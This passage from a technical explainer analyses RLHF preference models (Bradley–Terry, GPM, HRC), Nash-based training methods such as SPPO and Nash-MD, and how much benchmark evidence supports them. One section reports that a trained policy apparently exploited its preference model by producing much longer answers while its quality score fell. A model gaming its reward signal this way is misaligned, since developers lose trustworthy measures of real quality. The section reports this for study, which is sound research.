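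A narrower version of the claim is true, but it concerns exact odds in a model with few coordinates. Suppose five responses form a ring in which each has log-odds of 1 over the next two and −1 against the other two. A four-coordinate model needs all four coordinates to match these numbers exactly, and the five vectors must then sum to zero. Any sixth response's log-odds against the five must also sum to zero, so it can't beat them all. Two more coordinates would solve the problem. So would requiring the model to predict only which response in each pair the majority prefers, because the ring then fits in one plane at 72° intervals, which leaves two coordinates for the sixth response.

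The hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) that Huang and colleagues propose avoids the issue by adding an ordinary score:

s(i ≻ j) = r_i − r_j + (the GPM product of v_i and v_j).

The same network produces the score and the vector in one call. Before any scaling by the prompt, vectors of length 1 keep the cyclic part of the log-odds between −1 and 1. A response that scores 2 points higher than every response in a cycle therefore beats each of them with log-odds between 1 and 3, or 73% to 95% of the time, whichever way its vector points. The training code limits scores to a fixed range, so the score can outweigh the cyclic part only if that range is wide enough.

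A slightly larger GPM can express everything HRC can. Huang and colleagues note that HRC is itself a GPM in which one coordinate holds the score and another stays constant. Its advantage would have to be that a network learns a ranking more easily when it has a dedicated place for one. In their synthetic test with a cycle and a dominant response, HRC did learn the dominant response faster than a four-coordinate GPM.

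The model fully separates the general ranking (the score) from cycles (the vector term) only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector term contained some of the general ranking. A large vector term is therefore not in itself evidence of cyclic preferences.

### The best policy when there is no best response

In the 120° example, whichever response a developer picks, 70% of people prefer some other one. No response is best, and a more accurate preference model only makes this plainer. Munos and colleagues get around it by asking for the best policy instead. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that a person prefers a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′, averaged over prompts. The Nash objective is

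π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

The inner minimum finds the opponent that does best against π, and the outer maximum picks the policy whose toughest opponent does least well. Any policy ties with a copy of itself, so its worst-case win rate can't be above one half. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy achieves exactly one half. No other policy beats it more than half the time, so two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium.

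On a perfect cycle, π* gives each response a third of the time. An opponent that always answers A then ties a third of the time, wins 70% of comparisons against B and 30% against C, and so averages 50% overall. An opponent can beat any uneven mix. If the policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, an opponent that always answers C wins 55%.

The split is equal because the cycle is symmetric. Suppose instead that A beats B 90% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A only 60% of the time. Each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so C gets two thirds, and A and B get one sixth each.

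Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures respect a divided population better than reward maximization does. They describe three groups, each of which cares about only one of the three pairs of responses, whose combined opinions form a cycle. If the groups make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population, the Nash policy gives the three responses in those same proportions. A policy that only maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the same response, and it switches entirely to another if the first group becomes slightly larger than the others. The difference is smaller in real RLHF, which has a KL penalty. Here the highest and lowest fitted scores differ by only about 0.04, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy favors the top response over the bottom one by a factor of about 1.5.

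The Nash objective can also change which response is chosen when preferences contain no cycle. If one response beats every other, the Nash policy always gives that response, however narrow its wins. In the earlier example where A is the Condorcet winner but Bradley–Terry ranks B first, the Nash policy therefore always answers A. A developer who thought B was the better answer would consider the Nash policy worse than a reward model, because it follows the majority rather than the Borda score.

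### One round of SPPO

Nobody can search over all policies, so training approaches π* in rounds. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from an old method for solving games, in which each player repeatedly shifts weight toward whatever did well in the last round. For a language model, the update is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t | x)),

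where P(y ≻ π_t | x) is the chance that response y beats a fresh sample from the current policy, and η sets the step size. Taking logarithms gives the change that each response should undergo:

log[π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] = η P(y ≻ π_t | x) − log Z(x).

Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. It involves every possible response, so Wu and colleagues replace log Z(x) with η/2. A policy's average win rate against itself is always one half, which makes this nearly exact for small η. One round of SPPO then goes as follows:

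1. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t.
2. Use the preference model to compare them all, and average each response's win probabilities to get its estimated win rate P̂.
3. Train a new policy π_θ to minimize the average of

   (log[π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − η(P̂(y ≻ π_t | x) − ½))².

4. Make the result the current policy and start again.

Responses that win more than half the time become more probable, and those that win less become rarer.

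The first round closely resembles ordinary RLHF, because a response's win rate against the starting model is its Borda score. In the A-versus-B example, with all three responses equally common at the start and η = 1, the first three exact updates raise B more than A. By then C makes up less than two ninths of the samples, so beating C counts for less, and from the fourth update on A gains on B. The Nash objective differs from the Borda order because of this repeated play against a changing opponent.

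Wu and colleagues prove that if η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the average of the policies from T rounds approaches the Nash equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks at the same rate. The latest policy need not approach it. Suppose the policy in the 120° cycle starts at 50% A, 25% B and 25% C, again with η = 1. One update leaves A at 50%, cuts B to 23.7% and raises C to 26.3%, because C beats the overused A. C's growth later helps B, whose growth then helps A, so the policy circles. In this example, the exact update changes the KL divergence from the equal mix to the current policy by log Z − η/2 each round, which is positive unless the policy is already at the equal mix.

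In practice, SPPO training differs from the procedure in the theorem. Huang and colleagues, following the official SPPO settings, ran three rounds with five responses per prompt and tested the policies from individual rounds rather than their average. They also list a regularization coefficient of 0.001. If this is 1/η, as in Wu and colleagues' notation, then η is 1,000, and the loss is lowest when a response with a 70% win rate becomes e^200 times as probable. A single pass at a low learning rate can't produce a change close to that size, so the learning rate and the amount of training probably determine the real step size.

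SPPO could outperform DPO for a reason unrelated to the Bradley–Terry assumption. Its loss gives each response its own target, whereas DPO's loss fits only the gap between two responses, which can widen without the better response becoming more likely. A win for SPPO over DPO is therefore weak evidence that a more general preference model helps. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each ran a cleaner test, using SPPO once with win probabilities from a Bradley–Terry model and once with win probabilities from a general preference model.

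### Nash-MD, GPO and other variants

SPPO keeps each policy close to the one before it, but not to the starting model. *RSPO* (2025) warns that over several rounds the policy can drift to responses on which a small preference model such as PairRM is unreliable. Nash-MD, the earlier method of Munos and colleagues, has a safeguard against this. Before each update, it blends the current policy with the starting model π₀:

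π̃_t ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ) · π₀^(ηβ), and then π_{t+1} ∝ π̃_t · exp(η P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

The update starts from the blend and also uses it as the opponent. When β = 0, the blend is the current policy, and the update is the same as SPPO's.

Pulling the policy toward π₀ also stops it from circling. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy, not just the average, converges to the unique equilibrium of a game in which each player's payoff is reduced by β times its KL divergence from π₀. A developer therefore doesn't have to store old models and sample from them. The proven bound on the remaining KL divergence is 8/(β²(T + 1)), which at β = 0.1 is still about 8 after 100 updates, though actual convergence may be faster. The theorem assumes exact updates over all responses. For language models, Munos and colleagues use policy-gradient training and approximate the blended opponent by combining the two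 models' predictions one token at a time.

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Optimization (GPO) keeps the shape of SPPO's update but replaces the win probability with the average log-odds against the current policy, written s̄:

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · exp(s̄(y ≻ π_t)/β).

When Bradley–Terry holds, s̄ is the response's score minus the policy's average score. The update becomes π_t · exp(r/β), which is the standard RLHF solution with the current policy in place of the starting model. GPO therefore directly extends reward maximization, and comparing a GPM with a Bradley–Terry model under GPO changes the goal less than comparing SPPO with RLHF does. However, log-odds give lopsided preferences more weight. In the 90–60–60 cycle, GPO's equilibrium produces C 73% of the time, compared with 67% under the Nash objective.

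Other variants adjust the preference signal. *S-SPPO* (2026) scales SPPO's margin, P̂ − ½, by how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are. Huang and colleagues train with HRC on a schedule that starts with the score and adds the cyclic part later. In their main setting, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third, while the score has more than its normal weight throughout. Any gains in those policies therefore come from training in which cyclic preferences had a limited part.

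### When Bradley–Terry is true

If Bradley–Terry holds exactly and there is no KL penalty, the Nash objective and reward maximization both produce a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response, because that response beats every other.

A penalty separates them. The best penalized policy for reward maximization is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), while the Nash policy satisfies

π* ∝ π₀ · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β).

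Both raise high-scoring responses most, but a win probability can't exceed 1, whereas a score has no ceiling. Take two responses that the starting model produces equally often. The Nash policy favors the better one by a factor of exp((p − ½)/β), where p is its chance of winning. For small score gaps, p − ½ is about a quarter of the gap, so a fair comparison gives reward maximization a penalty four times as large:

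| Score gap | Reward maximization, β = 0.4 | Nash objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.65 times as often | 1.65 times as often |
| 2 | 148 times | 45 times |
| 4 | about 22,000 times | 124 times |

The Nash policy treats a response that wins 98% of the time almost the same as one that wins 99.9%, and a single huge score can't dominate it. This insensitivity to large scores would make a policy better if they are often mistakes, even when every human preference follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

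## How much accuracy the alternatives add, and what the tests can show

On the standard tests, general preference models usually beat Bradley–Terry by about one point of accuracy, which is close to the difference between two training runs with the same settings. A model that gives each response a single score could also answer every question in these tests correctly, so even a large gain would not show that the Bradley–Terry assumption had been the problem.

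### Gains on standard benchmarks

Most of these comparisons use RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A model gets the item right if it ranks the better response higher, so guessing scores 50%. The items fall into four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning (code and mathematics).

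In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same mixture of preference data, one as a Bradley–Terry reward model and the other as a pairwise model that takes both responses and outputs "A" or "B". The two scored similarly in chat (99.4% for Bradley–Terry, 98.3% for the pairwise model), hard chat (65.1% and 65.8%) and safety (87.8% and 89.7%), but the pairwise model scored much higher in reasoning, 94.7% against 86.4%. Dong and colleagues called the Bradley–Terry model comparable except on reasoning, and they used it to train their policy. It needs much less computation to rank many responses, and a penalty for long answers is easy to subtract from its score.

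Zhang and colleagues compared their GPM with Bradley–Terry models trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. With Gemma 2B as the base model, the best GPM averaged 82.29% over the four categories, and Bradley–Terry averaged 74.85%. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the averages were 91.90% and 90.56%.

The gain of more than seven points on the small model did not replicate when Huang and colleagues retrained both kinds of model on the same data, using a modified version of Zhang and colleagues' code. Their GPMs scored within a point of the originals, but their Bradley–Terry model scored 79.76%, almost five points higher than before. For the two vector sizes that both teams tried, the best GPM's lead therefore fell from 5.6 points to 1.2.

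The training temperature may explain the change. Huang and colleagues used the GPM's temperature of 0.1 for every model, while Zhang and colleagues list it only for the GPM. Temperature doesn't affect which preferences a Bradley–Terry model can represent, but a value of 0.1 makes small score gaps count for more during training.

Huang and colleagues also tested their models on a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses mostly new prompts from real users. On most items, a model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. The table gives the best result for each kind of model.

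| Benchmark and base model | Trained by | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, 2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
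| RewardBench 2, 8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

HRC, which adds a score to the GPM's vector, ranked first in every test Huang and colleagues ran on it, beating Bradley–Terry by 0.85 to 2.4 points. The GPM's lead over a retrained Bradley–Terry model is smaller, and it disappears on RewardBench 2 with the 8B base model. All these base models are small and date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that leading developers now train.

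### Is a one-point gap more than noise?

Two training runs with identical settings produce different reward models, because chance affects details such as the order of the data. Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley–Terry reward models, and the ones they describe in detail include two pairs with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs. The RewardBench 2 scores differ by 0.9 points in one pair and 1.0 in the other. Two pairs allow only a rough estimate, but they suggest that two runs with the same settings typically differ by about 0.95 points, which is more than HRC's 0.85-point lead on the 8B base. Huang and colleagues don't report how much their scores vary over repeated runs.

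The choice of test items adds more noise. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items in six domains, and the final score gives each domain equal weight. The 102 items in the smallest domain therefore count as much as the 495 in the largest. If two equally good models get different results on 10% of the items in every domain, chance alone would typically separate their final scores by about 0.9 points.

The smallest domain is called Ties, and Huang and colleagues emphasize it as evidence that HRC handles complex preferences better. Its prompts have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". With the 8B base, HRC scored 74.51% on Ties and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53%. That is 76 items out of 102 instead of 75. With the 2B base, the best HRC got 40 right and Bradley–Terry got 38. (All of the Ties scores that Huang and colleagues report are whole numbers of items out of 102, which suggests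 that they marked each item right or wrong instead of using the benchmark's own weighted score.)

Nearly all of HRC's gain on the 8B base comes from two other domains, Factuality and Focus. In Factuality, which tests whether a model can spot errors in a response, HRC got 18 more of the 475 items right. In Focus, which tests whether a response answers the user's question, it got 19 more of the 495 items right. It got 8 fewer of the 183 mathematics items right. By the same rough calculation as above, the gains in Factuality and Focus are each about two and a half standard errors, so the choice of items probably doesn't explain them, though differences between training runs still could.

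Headline figures also tend to come from the best of several attempts. Zhang and colleagues report 16 versions of the GPM on the 8B base, which differ in vector size and two architectural details. Their RewardBench averages run from 90.18% to 91.90%, and three fall below Bradley–Terry's 90.56%. The best version leads Bradley–Terry by 1.34 points, but the 16 versions lead by only 0.47 on average. If four equally good models each have a random error of about 0.7 points, the best of them will score about 0.7 points too high on average. Zhang and colleagues compared their best vector size with a single Bradley–Terry model, which had no vector size to choose.

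Huang and colleagues removed parts of HRC one at a time, which gives eight versions on each base model. On the 8B base, the versions average 70.69% on RewardBench 2, and seven of the eight beat Bradley–Terry. On the 2B base, all eight beat it, by 1.07 points on average. These results are better evidence than the headline figures because they don't depend on picking the best version. However, all eight comparisons on each base model use the same Bradley–Terry run. If that run scored a point too low by chance, every version's margin over it is a point too high. Scores also vary between versions by about as much as the gain. Dropping the rule that vectors have length 1 lowered the smaller 8B version's score by 0.97 points and raised the larger one's by 0.58.

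Malik and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Skywork data. It averages 70.3% over five domains, excluding Ties, which they score differently. On the same five, Huang and colleagues' best HRC model averages 70.2% and their Bradley–Terry model averages 69.4%. Malik and colleagues report the best of several settings and seeds, so their figure is probably somewhat high. Still, choosing better settings for a Bradley–Terry model seems to gain about as much as switching to HRC.

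The evidence suggests that HRC has a small real advantage on the 2B base, where its lead is larger and more consistent. On the 8B base, the advantage could easily be zero. Five or ten runs of each model with different random seeds would settle this, and would take only modest compute for models of this size.

### Constructed cycles

The GPM's advantage is much larger on data designed to contain cycles. Zhang and colleagues built such data from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that form a cycle if the criterion changes between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. They made four such datasets, each with 216 to 363 instances.

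The models were trained for 50 passes over the data and tested on other comparisons from the same dataset. The GPM scored 100% on all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

The Bradley–Terry result should be judged against a ceiling of 66.7%, not 100%, because any scores that put three responses in order get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. On three of the four datasets, Bradley–Terry came within about five points of this ceiling. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as close to random guessing, but a random order would get half the comparisons right on average. The best possible Bradley–Terry fit to a perfect cycle is a three-way tie, so the order it produces depends on small chance differences in training.

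Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beats the three in the cycle. Each prompt then has six comparisons, three of which involve this dominant response. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to about 75%, the level expected from always picking the dominant response and choosing at random in the other comparisons. It then rose toward 100% as the models learned the cycle. A GPM with two coordinates failed to capture the cycle. A model that gives each response a single score could get five of the six comparisons right, or 83%.

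These experiments show that a GPM or HRC can learn cycles from text when the labels contain them, but not that people's preferences contain cycles, because the cycles in the labels come from changing the criterion between comparisons. Someone who gave honesty and helpfulness the same weights every time would rank the three responses consistently. People may well change what they pay attention to between comparisons, but that has to be measured in their own choices.

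### Why one pair per prompt can't reveal misspecification

A larger lead on RewardBench would still leave open whether the Bradley–Terry assumption had been holding the reward model back. Suppose a prompt has two responses, and people prefer A to B with probability p. Now set the scores so that

r(A) − r(B) = log(p/(1 − p)).

Bradley–Terry predicts that annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p if A's score minus B's score is log(p/(1 − p)). Such a difference exists for any p between 0 and 1, and the scores for one prompt don't constrain the scores for another. So if every prompt comes with only one pair of responses, some reward function reproduces every preference probability in the dataset. Bradley–Terry isn't misspecified on such data, however much the annotators disagree, and collecting more prompts or more labels per pair doesn't change this.

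The Bradley–Terry assumption restricts preference probabilities only when comparisons form a loop, because the log-odds around a loop must add up to zero. Each independent loop gives one such equation, which real preferences might violate. If the comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs minus the number of responses, plus one.

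| Comparisons for one prompt | Responses | Pairs | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One better and one worse response | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One correct response against three wrong ones | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All pairs among three responses | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All pairs among four responses | 4 | 6 | 3 |

RewardBench belongs in the first row. Most of RewardBench 2 belongs in the second, because its scoring never compares the wrong responses with each other. For example, if people chose the correct response over the three wrong ones 90%, 70% and 55% of the time, one score per response could match all three rates. The correct response would score 0, and each wrong response would score minus its log-odds of losing to the correct one (−2.20, −0.85 and −0.20).

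The Ties domain contains loops because it compares several correct answers with several wrong ones. But a model only has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a wider gap between the two groups than within the correct group. It can do this perfectly by scoring every correct answer 1 and every wrong one 0, so ties are not a problem for Bradley–Terry.

A Bradley–Terry reward model could therefore score 100% on both benchmarks. In practice, models that give each response one score can also far exceed the results in the comparisons above. One of them, the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2, has the highest score in Malik and colleagues' table, at 84.1%. Huang and colleagues' 8B Bradley–Terry model got 30% of RewardBench 2 wrong, but its formula can't have made those errors unavoidable.

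The same argument applies to the pairwise model's lead in reasoning. We could convert its predicted probability for each item into a score gap and get Bradley–Terry scores with the same 94.7% accuracy. The reward model could represent the right answers to those items, but it hadn't learned which response was better.

Misspecification could still affect these results indirectly. If a network pools related prompts whose combined preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, the scores it learns may put some test pairs in the wrong order. A general preference model might avoid these errors, but better training settings could also raise benchmark accuracy, so accuracy alone can't identify the cause of a gain.

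### Other explanations for a gain

A pairwise model has an obvious advantage in reasoning because it can compare two solutions at the step where they differ. This advantage is unrelated to cycles, which seem least likely in reasoning because the items pair correct work with incorrect work.

Dong and colleagues' two models also differed in batch size and in learning rate, which was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the pairwise model and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the reward model. The pairwise model kept the language model's usual way of producing text, while the reward model needed a new final layer. Before any training on preferences, Llama 3 8B Instruct already scored 73.5% in reasoning when Dong and colleagues prompted it to judge. This ability may have been easier to build on in the pairwise model. A fair test of the Bradley–Terry assumption would hold all of this fixed and change only whether the output has to be a difference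 of scores.

The GPM is closer to a reward model, since it reads one response at a time, but it also has two extra parts: unit-length vectors and weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested it with and without each part. Averaging their RewardBench results over the four vector sizes gives:

| Version | 2B base | 8B base |
|---|---|---|
| GPM with unit length and prompt weights | 81.0 | 91.7 |
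| GPM with prompt weights only | 81.6 | 90.5 |
| GPM with unit length only | 80.5 | 90.9 |
| GPM with neither | 81.0 | 91.1 |
| Bradley–Terry, as Zhang and colleagues trained it | 74.9 | 90.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, as Huang and colleagues trained it | 79.8 | 90.5 |

All four versions of the GPM can represent cycles, so if that ability produced the gain, all four should show it. On the 8B base, they score from 0.1 points below to 1.1 points above Zhang and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model, depending on which extra parts they include. The version that does best on the 2B base does worst on the 8B base. This pattern looks more like noise, or sensitivity to how the model limits its outputs, than a steady benefit from representing cycles.

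A Bradley–Terry model could have similar parts, since limiting scores to a fixed range or multiplying all the scores for a prompt by the same number still leaves one score per response. Comparing the alternatives with such a model would separate the effect of these parts from the effect of the Bradley–Terry assumption. This matters because Sun and colleagues' classifiers often beat Bradley–Terry even on choices that followed its formula exactly, where the advantage could not have come from correcting a wrong assumption.

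### How benchmarks filter out disagreement

Bradley–Terry is most likely to fail where people disagree or weigh several qualities against each other. Malik and colleagues deliberately removed many such cases from their benchmark because they wanted its questions to have right answers. With preference labels, models would score well for agreeing with a particular person's taste.

For the Factuality domain, they used two AI models to judge which responses were accurate and discarded the items on which the judges disagreed, about 30%. For Safety, they left out several categories in which people debate what a model should do, including subjective matters and requests that treat the model as human. They also checked all the safety and mathematics items by hand. The wrong responses in Focus answer a slightly different question from the one in the prompt, so few people would prefer them.

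In the instruction-following domain, each prompt includes a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint is better than a good answer that breaks it. They avoided the question by taking all four responses to a prompt from the same model, so that quality would be similar, and by dropping the constraints that reduced quality the most. But these trade-offs are a natural source of both preference cycles and lasting disagreement. One person may care more about the constraint and another about quality, and the same person may change their mind as the difference in quality grows.

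These choices make sense for testing whether a reward model can recognize good work, but they also mean that predicting divided preferences perfectly would barely raise a model's score on RewardBench 2.

Using real human votes would bring the disagreement back, but it wouldn't be enough. Preference Proxy Evaluations, one of the benchmarks Malik and colleagues compare with their own, has a section of human votes from the website Chatbot Arena, but with only two responses per prompt. However much those votes disagree, some set of scores will fit them.

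### How much accuracy cycles could cost

The frequency of cycles gives a rough limit on what a model could gain by representing them. Suppose three responses form a cycle, and a share p of people agree with the majority in each comparison. A perfect predictor matches an individual's choice with probability p. A model that gives each response a single score must get at least one of the three majorities wrong, so it matches at most (1 + p)/3 of the time. The loss is (2p − 1)/3, which is 11 points if p is two thirds and 33 points if everyone agrees. For AI ratings, the constructed data give some indication of how common cycles are. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, and the largest of Zhang and colleagues' four datasets has 363 instances. If each instance is a separate prompt, that is less than 0.6%, even though the criterion changes between comparisons. At that rate, cycles would reduce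 accuracy by about 0.2 points, although a search with other criteria might find more of them. The comparisons above don't include a measured rate for human judgments. One stand-in is the rate in Liu and colleagues' simulation, where about 6% of randomly divided populations had cycles. If 6% of prompts had a three-way cycle with two-thirds majorities, the loss would be about 0.7 points. Real populations agree on many things, so their rate is probably lower. Bradley–Terry can also lose accuracy without any cycle, as in the earlier example where it ranks B above the Condorcet winner A and loses 6.7 points.

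### A test that could detect misspecification

A direct test needs at least three responses to the same prompt, compared in a loop, and enough labels to estimate each probability well. In the 70–70–75 example, the log-odds around the loop sum to a value about 0.60 away from the zero that Bradley–Terry predicts. Distinguishing this from zero by two standard errors would take about 170 independent labels on each pair, or roughly 500 for the prompt. At that rate, 80,000 labels, the size of the Skywork collection, would cover only about 160 prompts.

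Researchers who only want to know how common such errors are could collect fewer labels per prompt and estimate the average error over many prompts. They would also have to score the predicted probabilities, because a perfect model and the best Bradley–Terry fit have the same accuracy in this example. Their log losses differ by only about 0.004 per comparison, while the perfect model's loss is about 0.59. A general preference model would have to be very well trained for such a small advantage to show up.

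## Trained policies and the effect of strong optimization

Optimization magnifies small errors in the scores, so a general preference model that is only one point more accurate than a Bradley–Terry model could still produce a much better policy. So far the evidence for this is weak. Policies trained with general preference models often win more comparisons against a fixed opponent, but much of the lead comes from longer answers or from a change of training algorithm. In theory, misspecification should do the most damage under strong optimization, but none of the experiments below compares Bradley–Terry and general preference models at equal optimization pressure.

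### Win rates and answer length

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds with SPPO and, separately, with their own GPO. Each algorithm took its preferences from a Bradley–Terry model in one run and from a GPM in another, with a 2B or an 8B base for the preference model. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares the policy's answer to each prompt with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. AI judges tend to favor long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the policy would win if length gave it no advantage. These are the results after the third round:

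| Algorithm and preference model | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.34 | 23.07 | 1,959 |
| SPPO, 2B Bradley–Terry | 42.12 | 40.01 | 2,136 |
| SPPO, 2B GPM | 45.61 | 36.06 | 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8B Bradley–Terry | 40.92 | 42.55 | 1,948 |
| SPPO, 8B GPM | 41.64 | 39.45 | 2,385 |
| GPO, 2B Bradley–Terry | 44.20 | 42.21 | 2,151 |
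| GPO, 2B GPM | 48.25 | 37.74 | 2,582 |
| GPO, 8B Bradley–Terry | 38.56 | 40.37 | 1,969 |
| GPO, 8B GPM | 41.54 | 38.98 | 3,249 |

There are twelve such pairs of policies across the three rounds. In all twelve, the GPM policy has the higher raw win rate and the longer answers, but it has the higher length-controlled win rate in only two, both from the first round. Averaged over the four settings, its length-controlled rate is 0.3 points above Bradley–Terry's after one round, 1.6 below after two and 3.2 below after three. If misspecification did more harm as training went on, GPM's length-controlled rate should have risen relative to Bradley–Terry's.

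Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPM may be better at recognizing comprehensive answers, in which case the length correction would penalize a real strength. That may be part of the explanation, but one of their runs looks more like a policy exploiting its preference model. Under GPO with the 8B GPM, average response length rose from 2,115 to 3,249 tokens in the last round. The policy's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10 in two-turn conversations, fell from 8.13 to 7.54, below the 8.03 it had before any training. The matching Bradley–Terry policy scored 8.26.

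They also tried a version of GPO that divides each response's change in log-probability by its length. After one round with the 2B models, the length-controlled win rates were almost identical (45.55% for the GPM, 45.51% for Bradley–Terry), although the GPM policy's answers were still about 8% longer.

### Separating the algorithm from the preference model

In the 8B runs above, SPPO with a Bradley–Terry model raised the raw win rate by 17.6 points. Switching to the GPM added another 0.7 points. Comparing only the starting policy with the final GPM policy would make the whole 18-point gain look like an effect of the GPM.

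Huang and colleagues compared three setups, which separates the gain from HRC from the gain from changing its weights during training. They trained an 8B Llama policy for three rounds in each setup, using SPPO with a Bradley–Terry model, SPPO with HRC, or HRC with DSPPO, a schedule that changes the weights of HRC's two parts between rounds. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and on Arena-Hard, which measures win rates against an older GPT-4 on difficult prompts.

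| Step | AlpacaEval, length-controlled, 2B models | AlpacaEval, length-controlled, 8B models | Arena-Hard, 2B models | Arena-Hard, 8B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.13 | 33.13 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| SPPO with Bradley–Terry | +6.95 | +7.43 | +11.0 | +13.8 |
| HRC in place of Bradley–Terry | +2.92 | +0.06 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| Schedule added | +1.75 | +1.28 | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Final policy | 44.75 | 41.90 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

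HRC adds nearly 3 points on both benchmarks with the 2B preference models but almost nothing with the 8B models, so the benefit may shrink as preference models improve. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, not counting differences between training runs. Given that uncertainty, the 2B gain is suggestive at best, and the 8B gain can't be distinguished from zero.

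The GPM's length-controlled rate compared better with Bradley–Terry's in Huang and colleagues' runs than in Zhang and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues found it 0.2 points higher than Bradley–Terry's with the 2B models and 0.6 higher with the 8B models, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found it 4.0 and 3.1 points lower. In Huang and colleagues' Arena-Hard results, the GPM scored 1.2 points higher than Bradley–Terry with the 2B models and 2.5 lower with the 8B models. On MT-Bench, their starting policy scored 8.07. Both GPM policies scored lower, at 7.70 and 7.55, while the Bradley–Terry policies stayed close to the starting score, at 8.08 and 7.99.

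In a further experiment with a stronger policy, Gemma 2 9B, SPPO with Bradley–Terry raised the length-controlled win rate from 38.38% to 48.79%, and HRC with the schedule reached 52.20%. The experiment did not include HRC with plain SPPO, so we can't tell how much of the 3.4-point lead came from the new preference model and how much from the new schedule.

The judge is probably not the main source of doubt. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a human annotator on 88% of 500 answer pairs. HRC with the schedule also scored higher than Bradley–Terry with SPPO under two other judges, by 0.9 points with GPT-4.1 and 3.1 points with GPT-5 mini.

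Huang and colleagues tried nine versions of the HRC schedule with the 8B preference model. Their results suggest that HRC helps because of when it introduces each term, rather than because it represents cycles. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave a length-controlled rate of 40.56%, and constant, equal weights on the score and the vector term gave 40.62%. Starting with the score alone and adding the vector term later gave 41.90%, while starting with the vector term alone gave 38.66%.

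In two extreme versions, one of the two parts has a negative weight in every round, so training favors the opposite of that part's preferences. These versions are more informative. With the negative weight on the vector term, the policy still reached 40.15%, only half a point below the version with constant weights, so any cycles the vector term had learned contributed little. With the negative weight on the score, the policy reached 37.27%, four points better than before training. A vector term that had learned only cycles would be unlikely to produce that gain, so it had probably learned part of the general ranking too. The nonzero average of the vectors in another HRC model also suggests this.

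### Benchmarks with a fixed opponent

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every policy with the same reference answers, so a response's score on each prompt depends only on its probability of beating the reference answer. A policy could therefore get the best possible result by maximizing that single number for each prompt, even if the judge's preferences contained many cycles.

Which policy scores higher can also depend on the opponent. In the earlier population, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C. If the reference answer is C, always answering B wins 95% of comparisons and always answering A wins 60%. If the reference answer is A, always answering B wins 40% and always answering A ties. The Nash objective is to find a policy that does well against its toughest opponent, so a fair test has to compare trained policies with each other.

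Munos and colleagues did this in their original Nash-MD experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size, whose test accuracies peaked at about 78% and 76%, respectively. They then trained one policy with the reward model and twelve with the preference model, and asked PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, to compare the summaries. Each win rate comes from 2,000 samples, so the margin of error is at most 2.3 points.

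The best Nash-MD policy beat every other policy in the tournament, including the reward-trained policy, which it beat 59.8% of the time. But the reward-trained policy beat the starting model slightly more often than the Nash-MD policy did (99.0% against 98.2%), so a benchmark that used the starting model as its fixed opponent would have ranked the reward-trained policy higher.

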